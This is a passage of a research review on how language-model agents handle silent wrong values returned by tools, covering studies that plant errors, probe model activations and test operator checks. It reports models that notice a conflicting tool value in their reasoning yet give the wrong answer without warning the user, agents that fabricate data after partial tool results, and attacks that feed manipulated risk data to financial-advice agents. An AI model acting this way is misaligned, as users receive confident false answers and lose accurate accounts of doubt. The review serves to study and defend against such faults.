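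Most of the remainder problems were at least as easy to check as a sum, because Yang and colleagues drew both numbers from the same range. In about half of the problems, the first number is smaller than the second, so the remainder is just the first number. In another quarter, a single subtraction gives the remainder. This could explain why models adopted far fewer wrong remainders than wrong divisions, even though finding a remainder normally requires a division.

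The comparison between tool returns and user messages supports the same conclusion. On calculations they could solve by themselves, the models still adopted 39.4% of the executor's wrong numbers but only 0.2% of the user's. Their ability was the same in both cases, although their instructions may have differed.

This explanation works less well for facts. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that had flown to space without reaching orbit, after reading altered search results. Recalling a famous name is about as easy as a check can be. The models may have given more weight to the search results than to their memory, which is often reasonable for facts but shouldn't be necessary for a sum. Easy checks therefore seem to protect models in arithmetic, but for facts the models also need a reason to favor their own answer.

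### Why a correct answer is a poor measure of confidence

Override rates describe cases where a model can answer correctly, but that ability is only loosely related to how confident the model is. A model that firmly believes something false is confident but doesn't count as knowing the answer. A model that gets a question right only two thirds of the time has a 74% chance of giving at least two correct answers in three tries, which is enough to count the same as a model that is always right.

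Some correct answers also can't come from memory. Yang and colleagues included 15 papers published after every model's training data ended, and models sometimes stated their main claims correctly without the tool. A model could guess the main claim of *Human ticklishness is a widespread, culturally shared and bodily organized sensory experience*, for example, from its title. Models gave up 49.4% of their correct answers about these new papers, compared with 18.8% for older papers, which were mostly famous. They had answered correctly without the tool in both cases, but they probably knew the older papers much more firmly. This supports the idea that confidence protects a model from accepting wrong tool values, although the two groups of papers differ in other ways too.

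A correct answer to a calculation shows that the model can work out the result, but the model may not have done so before the tool returns a value. An agent that has handed the calculation to a tool probably hasn't, so it may have no prior answer to be confident in.

A model's confidence may also change once it has a tool, so a rating collected without the tool might not describe the model during a tool call. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) therefore measures confidence in wrong answers separately for models without tools, models prompted to use them, and models trained to use them.

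### Are changeable facts easier or harder to overturn?

Yang and colleagues also sorted their search questions by how often the answer changes. Adoption rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 66.1% for slow-changing facts and 76.6% for fast-changing ones, while the override rate stayed between 53.6% and 56.1%. The simplest explanation is that models can correctly answer fewer questions about changing facts without the tool, but their correct answers are overridden about equally often in all three groups.

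Although the average was steady, some models showed opposite trends. From unchanging to fast-changing facts, Gemini 3.7 Flash's override rate nearly doubled from 17.4% to 34.4%, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 80.6% to 50.0%.

Earlier work seems to contradict the rise in adoption, although the studies measured different things in very different models. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that documents change a model's answers less easily for changeable facts than for fixed ones. Llama-2, for example, switched to the answer in a passage in 78.4% of cases for fixed facts and 61.0% for changeable ones. Augenstein (2025) repeats the finding in a keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*.

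| | Marjanović and colleagues | Jeripity Venkata | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of changeability | Edits to the fact in Wikidata, an open database | Edits to the subject's whole Wikidata entry | Label for how often the answer changes |
| Models | Three, with about 7 billion parameters | Five, including GPT-5.5 | 14, including Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Correct without the text or tool | 7–13% | 40–62% | 55% on average |
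| What the model read | Wikipedia excerpts, half with the original answer | One false sentence | Altered search results |
| Changeable facts | Models switched less often | No effect | More adoption, similar override rate |

The models in *DYNAMICQA* rarely gave the correct answer on their own, and half of the passages were unaltered. The study therefore mostly tested whether the models could take a new answer from a passage, which is quite different from replacing a correct answer with a false one.

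The models also kept their own answers only slightly more often when the facts were changeable. Llama-2's rate of switching fell by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of cases in which it kept its own answer rose by only 3.2 points, from 6.2% to 9.4%. Most of the drop must therefore come from an increase in answers that matched neither its own answer nor the passage's. The other two models show the same pattern. Perhaps passages about frequently edited facts mention several possible answers, which would make the right one harder to pick out.

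The number of edits may not be a good measure of how changeable a fact is either. A film's director stays the same however often people edit the film's entry. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits did not predict resistance after accounting for popularity, but that analysis counted edits to any fact about a subject, not just the one in question.

The adoption figures from Yang and colleagues have a different problem. Some of their false answers had once been true, such as the name of a former chancellor. A model with outdated knowledge might already believe such an answer, and repeating it would count as adopting a false value. This would raise adoption for fast-changing facts without affecting the override rate, because the model's prior answer would be wrong. The model also knew the date, so it had good reason to trust a search result over its memory of a fact that changes every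 few months.

These findings do not clearly contradict each other. Changeable facts were harder for weak models to pick up from a passage, while stronger agents had memorized fewer such facts and relied more on search.

*DYNAMICQA* contains one result that counts against the idea that confidence protects a model. Marjanović and colleagues measured how much a model's repeated answers differed in meaning, which should be a sign of uncertainty. For Llama-2, this measure had a correlation of only 0.003 with how far a passage shifted the model's answers. But Llama-2 got about nine in ten of these questions wrong without a passage, so the result is weak evidence about models with firm and correct beliefs.

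### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied error size and confidence together in live tool calls, so they can't test the Bayesian example's prediction that confidence matters more for large errors than for small ones.

Varlamov and colleagues came closest to testing error size and confidence together. For 443 of their questions, they had two wrong answers, one close to the truth and one from a more distant period or country. When the models' own answers were wrong, all the models repeated the distant answer less often than the close one. When their own answers were right, none of the four instruction-tuned models kept them significantly more often with the distant answer than with the close one. The weighing view predicts that distance matters most when a model knows the answer. However, the test used only two distances, recorded whether the models' own answers were right but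 not how confident they were, and supplied a finished tool call. A model could also reject the distant answer without going back to its own.

A better test would use questions with numerical answers and let agents make their own tool calls. Researchers could ask each question 20 times without the tool to find the model's typical answer and how much its answers vary. The tool would then return fixed positive multiples of that typical answer, such as 1, 1.1, 1.5, 3 and 10. Some questions should be easy to check and others hard, with the same spread of answers without the tool in both groups, to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of how hard an answer is to check. Researchers could also vary confidence directly by training an open model on invented facts and repeating some more often than others.

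If models weigh the tool's value against their own estimate, sure and unsure models should accept wrong values at nearly the same rate when the error is the same multiple of the spread in each model's own estimates. If they defer to the tool, the rate should stay high however large that multiple is. A difference between easy and hard checks at the same level of confidence would show that the effort of checking matters by itself.

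The experiment would be large but feasible, at about 11,700 runs per model. Researchers would need about 390 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between adoption rates of 50% and 60%, and there would be 30 conditions (five multiples, three levels of confidence and two levels of difficulty).

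## Noticing a wrong value and passing it on anyway

An adoption rate is based only on final answers, so it can't show whether a model missed an error or noticed it and reported the wrong value anyway. In Yang and colleagues' code-executor test, GPT-5.4 mini adopted 48.8% of the milder errors and the smaller Qwen reasoning model adopted 39.4%. Despite these fairly similar rates, the Qwen model expressed doubt in most of the runs in which it adopted a wrong number, while GPT-5.4 mini expressed almost none.

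### Four possible outcomes

Sorting runs by both the final answer and any sign of doubt gives four outcomes.

| | Model adopted the wrong value | Model gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of doubt | Unnoticed and adopted | Silently corrected |
| Some sign of doubt | Noticed and adopted | Noticed and rejected |

If models react only to error messages, they should fail to notice most of the wrong values they adopt, because a normal-looking return gives them no reason for doubt. If they weigh values against their own estimates, they should usually reject the ones they doubt. Neither view predicts that models will often notice a wrong value and adopt it anyway, so measuring how often they do tests both views.

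Silent correction is harder to interpret because the model may have detected a problem with the value without reporting it, found the right answer in a later tool call, or never used the wrong value.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Yang and colleagues examined runs in which six models had adopted a plausible wrong value. Another language model read the reasoning attached to each final response, without seeing the answer. It recorded whether the tested model had called a tool return wrong, suspicious or inconsistent in that reasoning, and whether the correct value appeared there. The table shows the results for the code executor and omits two Gemini models that had almost no readable reasoning.

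| Model | Adopting runs with readable reasoning | Mentioned a conflict | Stated the correct value | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 173 of 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 355 of 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 499 of 544 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 368 of 439 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The smaller Qwen model adopted a wrong number in 355 of 900 runs, and it showed some sign of doubt in all but 43 of those. In most of the 355, it had written down the correct value. The executor altered every number it returned, so the model must have worked out that value itself. For example, a model might calculate that 12.5 × 9.84 is 123, see 184.5 from the tool, and answer 184.5. The model didn't necessarily believe its own result, because the label for these runs also covers cases where a model dismissed the correct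 value as its own mistake.

The models expressed doubt less often in search. The two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs where they adopted the wrong value, and stated the correct answer in 17.6% and 28.5% of those runs.

The conflict rates probably overstate how often the models detected the planted error. The label includes remarks about rounding and formatting, and when people checked a sample of search runs, they disagreed with about 16% of the conflicts the labelling model found. Yang and colleagues also give no conflict rate for correct returns, so we can't subtract the doubt that models express even when the value is right. On the other hand, they looked only at the reasoning attached to the final response, so the rates miss doubts that a model expressed only earlier in the run.

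The low rates for the GPT models are much less informative because OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, and a summary can omit a doubt. Google also provides only summaries. Among the code-executor runs in which the two Gemini models adopted the wrong value, only three runs for one model and five for the other had a readable summary, which is too few to support any conclusion.

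### Few warnings reach the user

A model that can't decide between two values can still tell the user about the conflict, but models rarely did. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that used a wrong value from search or the code executor included a warning. Two thirds of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted the wrong value. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate was 1.5%.

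The prompts fixed the form of only the last line and left room above it for a warning, so the required format doesn't explain why a model would leave one out. Muse did write warnings there, although it still adopted most of the similar real answers in search. Its users therefore often got a false answer with a warning, which helps a person who reads the whole reply but not a program that reads only the last line.

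A model's final confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers from three models that had used Python or Wikipedia. Even when the evidence was contradictory or irrelevant, the models gave their wrong answer a probability of at least 80% in 98.2% of cases. In a manual review of 240 wrong runs, the most common failure (34.6%) was that the model absorbed contradictory evidence, while in 15.0% it misinterpreted correct evidence. Not all of these failures are silent faults, since many aren't explained by wrong tool output, but they show that a model can absorb conflicting evidence and still end up sure of a wrong answer.

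### Signs of doubt outside the text

Tool calls offer some evidence about models whose reasoning is hidden. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned wrong numbers than when it returned correct ones, and Yang and colleagues found a smaller increase in search. Models may therefore notice more than they write down. But the executor made the same error on every call, so repeating a calculation would have made the doubt seem unfounded.

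Extra tool calls are an imperfect sign that a model has noticed a fault, because it can change its next action without noticing one. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models changed their next action more often than their standard counterparts but treated fewer results as problems. The two groups recovered from faults about equally often.

Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of the fault inside three open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish accepted correct returns from adopted wrong ones, using activations from just after the first tool return. The probe scored 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000 on the three models. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random wrong return above a random correct one, and guessing gives 0.5. The activations therefore contained information that separates wrong values from correct ones,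 but the models still adopted every one of these wrong values.

The probe may have picked up on the unusual digits that multiplying a tidy result by an arbitrary factor can produce, so its results don't show that the models knew the values were wrong. Yang and colleagues also shifted the models' activations in the direction that distinguishes wrong returns from correct ones. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. In Gemma 4 31B, however, the same shift reduced accuracy from 17% to 7%, while shifting the opposite way raised it to as much as 36%. If this direction simply represented doubt about the tool, shifting towards it should have helped both models.

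### Does noticing lead to rejection?

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied how often five recent models disclose a conflict between a document and what they know. The documents were in the prompt rather than returned by a tool. They used only multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time on its own. Each model read a document supporting a wrong option, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and chose an answer.

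The models mostly chose the document's answer on every dataset except one with openly counterfactual claims. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned the conflict. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without mentioning a problem. Luo and colleagues also found flagged adoption, in which the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. This was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

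Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the justification that a user would see, which matches the pattern in Yang and colleagues' traces. Claude mentioned it more often in the justification, where it disclosed many conflicts that were absent from its reasoning. Searching only the reasoning for doubt would therefore have missed many of the cases in which Claude noticed a conflict.

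All five models kept their own answers far more often when they flagged the conflict. Noticing the conflict may protect a model, but a model could also reject the document first and then flag the conflict to justify that choice. An implausible document may also cause both the flag and the rejection.

Models can also reach the right answer without flagging anything. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, then replaced one important tool return in each run and let all later calls work normally. This produced 3,175 altered runs across three models and six kinds of alteration. In 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent still gave the correct answer, and in 54.8% it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both figures are shares of the same runs,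 about 63% of the correct answers came without that acknowledgment.

The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually not when it was wrong but fluent. This fits the idea that a wrong value is easiest to catch when it has the wrong type. Recovery depended more on the model than on the kind of alteration. Depending on the condition, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

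This recovery rate looks far better than Yang and colleagues' results, but the task was easier. Every run had succeeded before the alteration, and later searches could supply the correct fact, so an agent could recover without realising that an earlier return was wrong. Kraishan also corrupted only one return per run and found that noticing the error was only modestly associated with recovery. The association was weaker when runs were compared within the same model.

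A better test is to make a model notice the wrong value and see whether its answer changes. *Sell Me This Stock* did something close to this with agents that recommend investments from manipulated tool data. A check against the model's own knowledge flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, yet the recommendations were no more suitable overall. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly found that search agents rarely stop querying a source after judging its results useless.

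In another setting, models did act on their own judgment. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models unpredictable questions, such as whether a share price would rise over the next ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search for more information or decline. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether a question could be answered, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time at the level with the most evidence. Across conditions, they then answered only 0.4% of the questions they had called unpredictable.

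The difference may be that "unpredictable" leads directly to declining, which is one of the available actions. Flagging a wrong figure in a financial report doesn't supply the right one, so an agent that still has to make a recommendation may use the wrong figure anyway.

Without the instruction to judge first, adding a panel of market data raised the share of questions that models answered from 6.5% to 54.0%. Their stated probabilities barely moved, with the average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Much of the increase in answers came from a greater willingness to give nearly even forecasts, since Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment, including "50%". Only 7.5% of questions with the full panel got a probability at least 15 points from 50%. The results therefore don't clearly show that models' actions changed while their beliefs stayed the same. These questions also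 had no knowable answer, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong tool values.

### When weighing does not decide the answer

The Qwen traces are strong evidence against the strict deference view. We would not expect a model that only copied its tool to calculate the correct value and remark that the tool's number is different. These two models, at least, compared the tool's number with something else, as the weighing view predicts, and then often gave the tool's number anyway.

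The weighing view could again explain why the model adopted the number by supposing that the model treats the tool as very reliable. But the assumed reliability would have to be much higher than 0.99 to also justify keeping quiet about the conflict. At 0.99, the earlier table gives an 83% probability that the tool is right, which leaves a 17% chance that the answer is wrong, and that is well worth mentioning to the user.

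Another possible explanation is that the models were following instructions. The code-executor prompt told them to use the tool to solve the problem, so a model might doubt the number and still report it as the answer the user had asked for. Zhao and colleagues found direct evidence that framing matters. They took questions that three models could answer correctly and confidently but got wrong when given a misleading clue, and presented the same clue in different ways. On average, the models switched to a wrong answer in 49.8% of cases when the clue was framed as a tool result, and in 19.1% when the prompt also limited how much authority to give it. A frame that encouraged reflection raised the rate to 69.2%.

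A model therefore seems to compare a value with its own knowledge and decide which value to report in partly separate steps. The size of an error could strongly affect whether a model notices it but only weakly affect what the model does next. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models writing tasks based on false documents. One task was to update an emergency department's protocol for stab wounds using an article that recommended the wrong procedure. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. Yet four of the five models did the requested task at almost every level of plausibility, sometimes with a correction. Only Claude Sonnet 5 refused noticeably more often when the claims were absurd.

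## Which silent faults will pass in deployment, and which checks catch them

The silent faults most likely to pass are ordinary-looking values that a model cannot estimate, such as yesterday's exchange rate. Most of the studies planted random multiples or false names, but faults in real services tend to have causes such as a stale cache, a query that fetches the wrong row, or a mix-up between two units. The findings still allow rough predictions about these faults and suggest which checks are worth running.

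### Eight common faults

The table below applies the findings to eight faults, using invented values. The predictions in the last column are inferences, since none of the studies compared these faults side by side.

| Fault (correct → returned) | Deviation | Type and sign kept? | Can the model know or cheaply compute the answer? | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale price: 1.172 → 1.160 dollars per euro | 1% | Yes | No, the rate is too recent | Almost always passes |
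| Neighbouring record: order 4417's total (€71.50) → order 4418's (€64.90) | Any size, here 9% | Yes | No, the data are private | Usually passes, unless the return shows the wrong order number |
| Off-by-one date: 15 March → 14 March | One day | Yes | Rarely | Almost always passes |
| Dropped list item: 8 invoices → 7 | One item | Yes | Only if it knows how many to expect | Usually passes and makes totals wrong |
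| Kilogram–pound mix-up: 70 kg → 154 kg | Factor of 2.2 | Yes | Roughly, for familiar things | Often passes |
| Thousandfold unit error: 500 mg → 500 g | Factor of 1,000 | Yes | Roughly, for most physical quantities | Usually noticed, but may pass in private data |
| Flipped sign: 123 → −123 | Twice the value | Sign reversed | Often, from a simple rule | Usually rejected if a negative value is impossible |
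| Zero placeholder: 38 → 0 | The whole value | Type kept, sign lost | Only whether zero is possible | A price of 0 is noticed, a stock level of 0 passes |

The safest prediction is that models will accept a stale price, because both views of tool use imply it. An error of 1% is far too small to look implausible, and the returned value has the expected format. In the search test by Yang and colleagues, models adopted 76.6% of plausible false answers about fast-changing facts, although they could answer some of those questions without search. No model can know today's exchange rate from its training, so models probably accept wrong live prices even more often.

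A neighbouring record is just as plausible, but if it includes its order number, an agent can spot the error by comparing that number with the one it requested, without knowing anything else about the order. It is unclear how often agents do this unprompted.

Dropped items are hard to notice unless something fixes the length of the list. In *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a tool to solve x² − 11x + 24 = 0 and got only the root 8. It remarked that a quadratic equation typically has two solutions, factored the expression and found the missing root, 3. No such rule fixes the length of a list of invoices. Even an agent that notices a gap may fill it with made-up data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) put nine types of fault into 30 multi-step tasks and found that partial data led to the most fabrication, in up to 38% of runs, while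 agents tended to admit failure after outright denials.

The two unit errors differ mainly in how accurate an estimate the model needs to catch them. In the earlier dose example, the confident model was equally inclined to trust and distrust the tool when the value was off by a factor of 2.2. A model could probably tell that a newborn doesn't weigh 7.7 kg, but an adult may well weigh 154 kg, and a parcel can weigh almost anything. A thousandfold error should be obvious for any familiar quantity, but this is an extrapolation. The largest errors in the studies were tenfold in ClashEval and about a hundredfold in Yang and colleagues' code executor, where GPT-5.4 nano accepted more than half of the harsh errors.

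The prediction for signs rests on the calculation results, where models accepted far fewer wrong values with a reversed sign than wrong values with the correct sign. A change of €250 in an account balance could just as well be −€250, so a reversed sign should pass far more often there. There is no comparable evidence for zeros, because ClashEval and the code-executor test multiplied or divided the correct values, which never turns a nonzero value into exactly zero. Presumably models reject a zero, like a minus sign, only where a simple rule excludes it.

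### Why incident logs mislead

Operators often learn about faults from incident logs, which contain only faults that an agent or a person noticed. If large errors are easier to notice, the log will make them look more common than they are. Suppose a tool produces 90 small silent faults and 10 large ones, and agents notice 30% of the small faults and 80% of the large ones. If the log contains exactly the faults that agents notice, it will list 27 small faults and 8 large ones, so large faults will make up about 23% of the log but only 10% of all the faults.

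| | Faults | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| Large | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Share that are large | 10% | 23% | 3% |

Large faults make up 23% of the log but only 3% of the faults that agents miss. Blocking extreme values would stop at most 2 of the 65 missed faults.

If the operator knew the two detection rates, they could divide each logged count by its rate to recover the true counts (27/0.3 = 90 and 8/0.8 = 10). They can't calculate those rates from the log, because it contains no missed faults. They would have to plant known errors, ideally in a test copy of the system, and count how many the agents notice.

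Real logs would also contain false alarms. If the 100 faults occurred among 100,000 returns and agents doubted just 1% of the correct ones, the log would have 999 false alarms and 35 real faults. Kraishan's agents treated 26.8% of fault-free results as a problem, so 1% is optimistic. Models also often doubt a value and then report it anyway, so a fault in the log may still have reached the user.

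A few missed large faults can do more harm than many missed small ones. If each missed small fault costs €10, the 63 of them cost €630, so the two missed large faults cost more in total only if they average more than €315 each. That is quite possible when a large error leads to a thousandfold overdose. But large errors are often stopped by something else, for example when a bank rejects the payment.

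A small error can be harmless or decisive depending on how the agent uses the value. An exchange rate that is 1% off hardly matters for a holiday budget, but it loses 600 dollars on the 50,000 euros in the earlier example. A date that is one day off may be trivial in a biography but cause a missed deadline in a lawsuit. To decide where to add checks, an operator should work out how far each value could move before the decision changes. For a value close to a legal or medical limit, that margin can be much smaller than any error a model would notice.

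### Small shifts in financial advice

*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wrong data changed an agent's decisions. Seven models advised ten simulated clients over 23 turns each. In every turn, the agent could look up ten stocks, each with a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative), before recommending a shortlist. The full attack reversed the scores, so that Tesla's 5 became a 1. It also changed the volatility figures to match, added misleading headlines and inserted a risky fund with a low risk score.

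The researchers also tested a milder version of the attack, only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. No risk score moved by more than one point, the other figures changed less than in the full attack, and there were no false headlines. A monitor that flags scores more than one point off would never have raised an alarm. The researchers compared each shortlist with one from a session with correct data, and combined differences in order and membership into a drift score, where 0 means identical lists. The milder version produced a drift of 0.233, which is 61% of the full attack's 0.384.

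The 61% overstates the effect of the small shifts, because even two sessions with correct data differed by 0.174. Subtracting this from both drift scores leaves 0.059 and 0.210, so the small shifts caused about 28% of the additional drift. The paper also reports that false headlines alone caused significant drift, but the same subtraction reduces their score from 0.176 to 0.002.

The results for risk are less affected by this problem. With correct data, the riskiest recommended stock exceeded the client's limit by 1.38 points on average. This rose to 1.55 with the small shifts and 1.65 with the full attack, so the small shifts caused 61% of the increase by this measure too. The exact share is uncertain because the average presumably also varies between clean sessions. Even with correct data, the agent recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the client in 78.3% of turns.

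A standard measure of ranking quality was 0.744 with correct data, 0.759 with the small shifts and 0.723 with the full attack. An operator who monitored only this number would probably have missed the problem.

According to the abstract, no agent questioned the reliability of the data in 1,563 corrupted turns, even though the full attack used in these turns included reversed risk scores. But the appendix mentions about five turns in which Claude remarked on the reversal before accepting the other false figures. Claude also often described Tesla's false score of 1 as the "highest risk", as if low scores meant high risk. It apparently knew that Tesla was a risky stock and reinterpreted the scale to fit. That is hard to reconcile with pure deference to the tool, although the knowledge rarely protected the client.

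### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

A planted fault almost always changes a value that the answer depends on, while many natural errors are irrelevant to the answer. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few figures for natural errors. Its agent answered multiple-choice questions about images using tools that read text, detect objects or estimate depth. The researchers had the model choose an answer immediately before and after each tool call. In 309 cases, the model's answer before the call was correct and the tool then made a natural error. The model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%).

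This is well below the average override rates of 27% to 56% for plausible planted errors in Yang and colleagues' three main tests. A misread shop sign in the background doesn't matter if the question is about the colour of a car. The model also still had the image as evidence. When the researchers planted a report that directly contradicted the image by saying an object in plain view was absent, the model's average probability that the object was visible fell from 0.993 to 0.142.

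Even the 13.9% may not be due to the tool errors. Across all 15,782 calls in the main test, whether the tool was right or wrong, 9.9% turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Since not every call began with a correct answer, the rate among those that did must have been higher. Faulty returns may therefore have done little more damage than tool returns in general. The 13.9% is also uncertain because a model judged which returns were faulty, and two rounds of its judgments disagreed on 35% of the cases.

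When real faults affect the answer, they may be harder to notice than planted ones. Multiplying a price by a random factor can produce odd digits, such as €71.50 becoming €78.2639. Yesterday's price or a neighbouring order's total is a real value, so its digits look normal, and it usually fits the fields around it. In this respect, the former chancellors in the search test resemble stale data more closely than the random multiples do.

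Real faults can also last longer than the ones in these studies. Kraishan corrupted one return per run, and half of the corruptions occurred by the second step. In *When Tools Lie*, 96% of the corruptions affected the first tool call. In both studies, an agent that repeats the call gets the correct value. With a stale cache or a mislabelled unit, a repeated call will usually return the same wrong value, and may do so late in a long task, after the agent has based several decisions on it.

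Finally, the agent itself may cause a fault by sending a mistaken request. When Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs, 11 gave a normal-looking answer to at least one kind of plausible mistake. Some ignored a misnamed filter, some dropped a filter value with a typo, and some cut a page short without warning. Repeating the mistaken request won't catch the fault, however reliable the service is. Perturbation studies that corrupt a correct return miss this kind of fault because their requests are valid.

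### Checks that run in code

The simplest check is a range limit, which rejects any value outside fixed bounds. A limit of 300 kg for a person's weight would always stop a thousandfold error, but it would accept 154 kg for someone who weighs 70 kg. Range limits mostly catch errors that capable models also catch, and they miss stale prices, neighbouring records and wrong dates. They are still worth having because they take almost no effort or computation and can block a value before it reaches the model.

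A tighter check compares each value with a trusted reference. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues found that an alarm for deviations of more than one point would have caught the full attack in every turn. With a two-point threshold, it would have caught the attack in only 18.3% of the turns with Qwen2.5-7B. That model requested a short list of stocks, which often left out the most heavily altered ones, so the monitor never checked them. The monitor should therefore inspect the data before the tool shortens the list.

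A threshold isn't always necessary. The risk scores in this study were fixed whole numbers, so an exact comparison would also have caught the one-point shifts. Thresholds make sense for values that change, such as prices, and those are the values in which small errors pass.

Another check is to compare a value with its own past and raise an alarm when it jumps. This needs no reference, but it can't detect a fault that was there from the start. In the financial test, such a monitor caught none of the turns when the fault was constant, and raised an alarm in 41% to 56% of turns when the fault came and went at random. It would miss a stale price, because a stale price doesn't change.

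Dip and colleagues get better results by checking relations that must hold between several correct returns. For example, a catalogue's counts of frozen and unfrozen samples should add up to the total. If the catalogue ignores the filter, both counts equal the total and their sum is twice what it should be. Such checks reduced the share of wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% in seven open models and from 70.2% to 0.5% in three frontier models, without any loss on tasks that had no fault.

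Most of this improvement came from refusing to answer, since the system usually said the count could not be determined when a check failed. At a fault rate of 25%, it answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. That is a good trade where a wrong count would do harm, but an operator who needs every answer would have to find the remaining third another way. The method also misses faults that leave the relations intact. For example, a day-old catalogue would pass because its frozen and unfrozen samples still add up to its total.

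### Using the model's confidence

If a model is often right when it is sure, a program could use that confidence to choose between the model's own answer and the returned value. Wu and colleagues tried this on ClashEval by comparing the average token probability of the answer with and without the document and keeping the answer with the higher probability. Because models give systematically higher probabilities to answers they read in a document, the researchers also tried a calibrated version, which ranks each probability among others of the same kind (with or without the document) and compares the ranks.

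| GPT-4o on ClashEval | No correction | Raw probabilities | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| Wrongly followed the document | 30.4% | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Wrongly kept its own answer | 2.1% | 4.3% | 8.5% |

The calibrated version raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, but GPT-4o kept its own wrong answers four times as often. Like the "context bias" discussed earlier, the two error rates seem to use a denominator twice as large as it should be, so they are doubled here. When only the model was right, it followed the document in 21% of cases, down from 61%. When only the document was right, the model kept its own answer in 17% of cases, up from 4%.

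Whether the correction is an improvement depends on how often the tool is wrong. It removes about 39 errors per 100 conflicts in which the model is right and adds about 13 per 100 in which the tool is right, so it reduces total errors only if the tool is wrong in more than a quarter of conflicts. ClashEval gave both kinds of conflict equal weight, which favours the correction. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly unaided. If the tool's errors are independent of the model's, the correction would break even when the tool is wrong about 27% of the time. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, it would add far more errors than it removed.

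An operator could overrule fewer correct tool values by requiring much stronger evidence first. The correction would then catch fewer faults, mostly those where the model is very sure. It would also be more useful for triggering a second look than for choosing the answer, since a false alarm would then lead only to an extra call.

A confidence-based trigger can't distinguish wrong tool values from right ones when the model has no prior answer. For example, no model can be sure of a customer's balance before looking it up. If the system checks a value only when it contradicts an answer the model was confident in, it will miss every wrong balance, and if it checks whenever the model is unsure, it will check every balance, right or wrong.

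News questions in ClashEval come close to this situation, since GPT-4o could answer hardly any of them without a document. Token probability can also be high when a model doesn't know the answer. Llama-3 got only 16.5% of the questions about names right without a document, but the average probability of its answers was 77%. A trigger based on token probability would often have flagged correct documents.

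### Asking the model to check

Some operators will prefer to add an instruction to the prompt, which requires neither token probabilities nor extra code. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. One told the model to compare tool returns with its prior knowledge and the task's constraints, another to verify conflicting returns with further tool calls, and the third to report conflicts to the user.

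| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy with correct returns | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy with correct returns | Code executor: adoption | Code executor: accuracy with correct returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
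| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

Comparing and verifying lowered adoption by about 4 to 10 percentage points, so most of the problem remains. The drop for search is partly an artefact, because the instructions also changed which questions led to a planted answer. On the same questions, comparing lowered adoption by 5.3 points and verifying by 4.0. Comparing also made models reject more correct results from search and the sub-agent. Verifying did not, so it is the better default.

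Individual models reacted very differently to the instructions, which the averages don't show. The instruction to verify lowered GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong calculations by 29 points but hardly changed Gemma 4 31B's. The instruction to disclose raised Muse Glimmer's adoption of false summaries by 11.5 points, for no obvious reason. An operator would have to test an instruction on the model in use.

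Running a program that prints 1 would have exposed the code executor's constant error factor. If the factor was 1.5, the program would have returned 1.5. Occasionally sending a tool a request with a known answer is an easy way to find lasting faults like this, even when the model doesn't know the answer to the real question.

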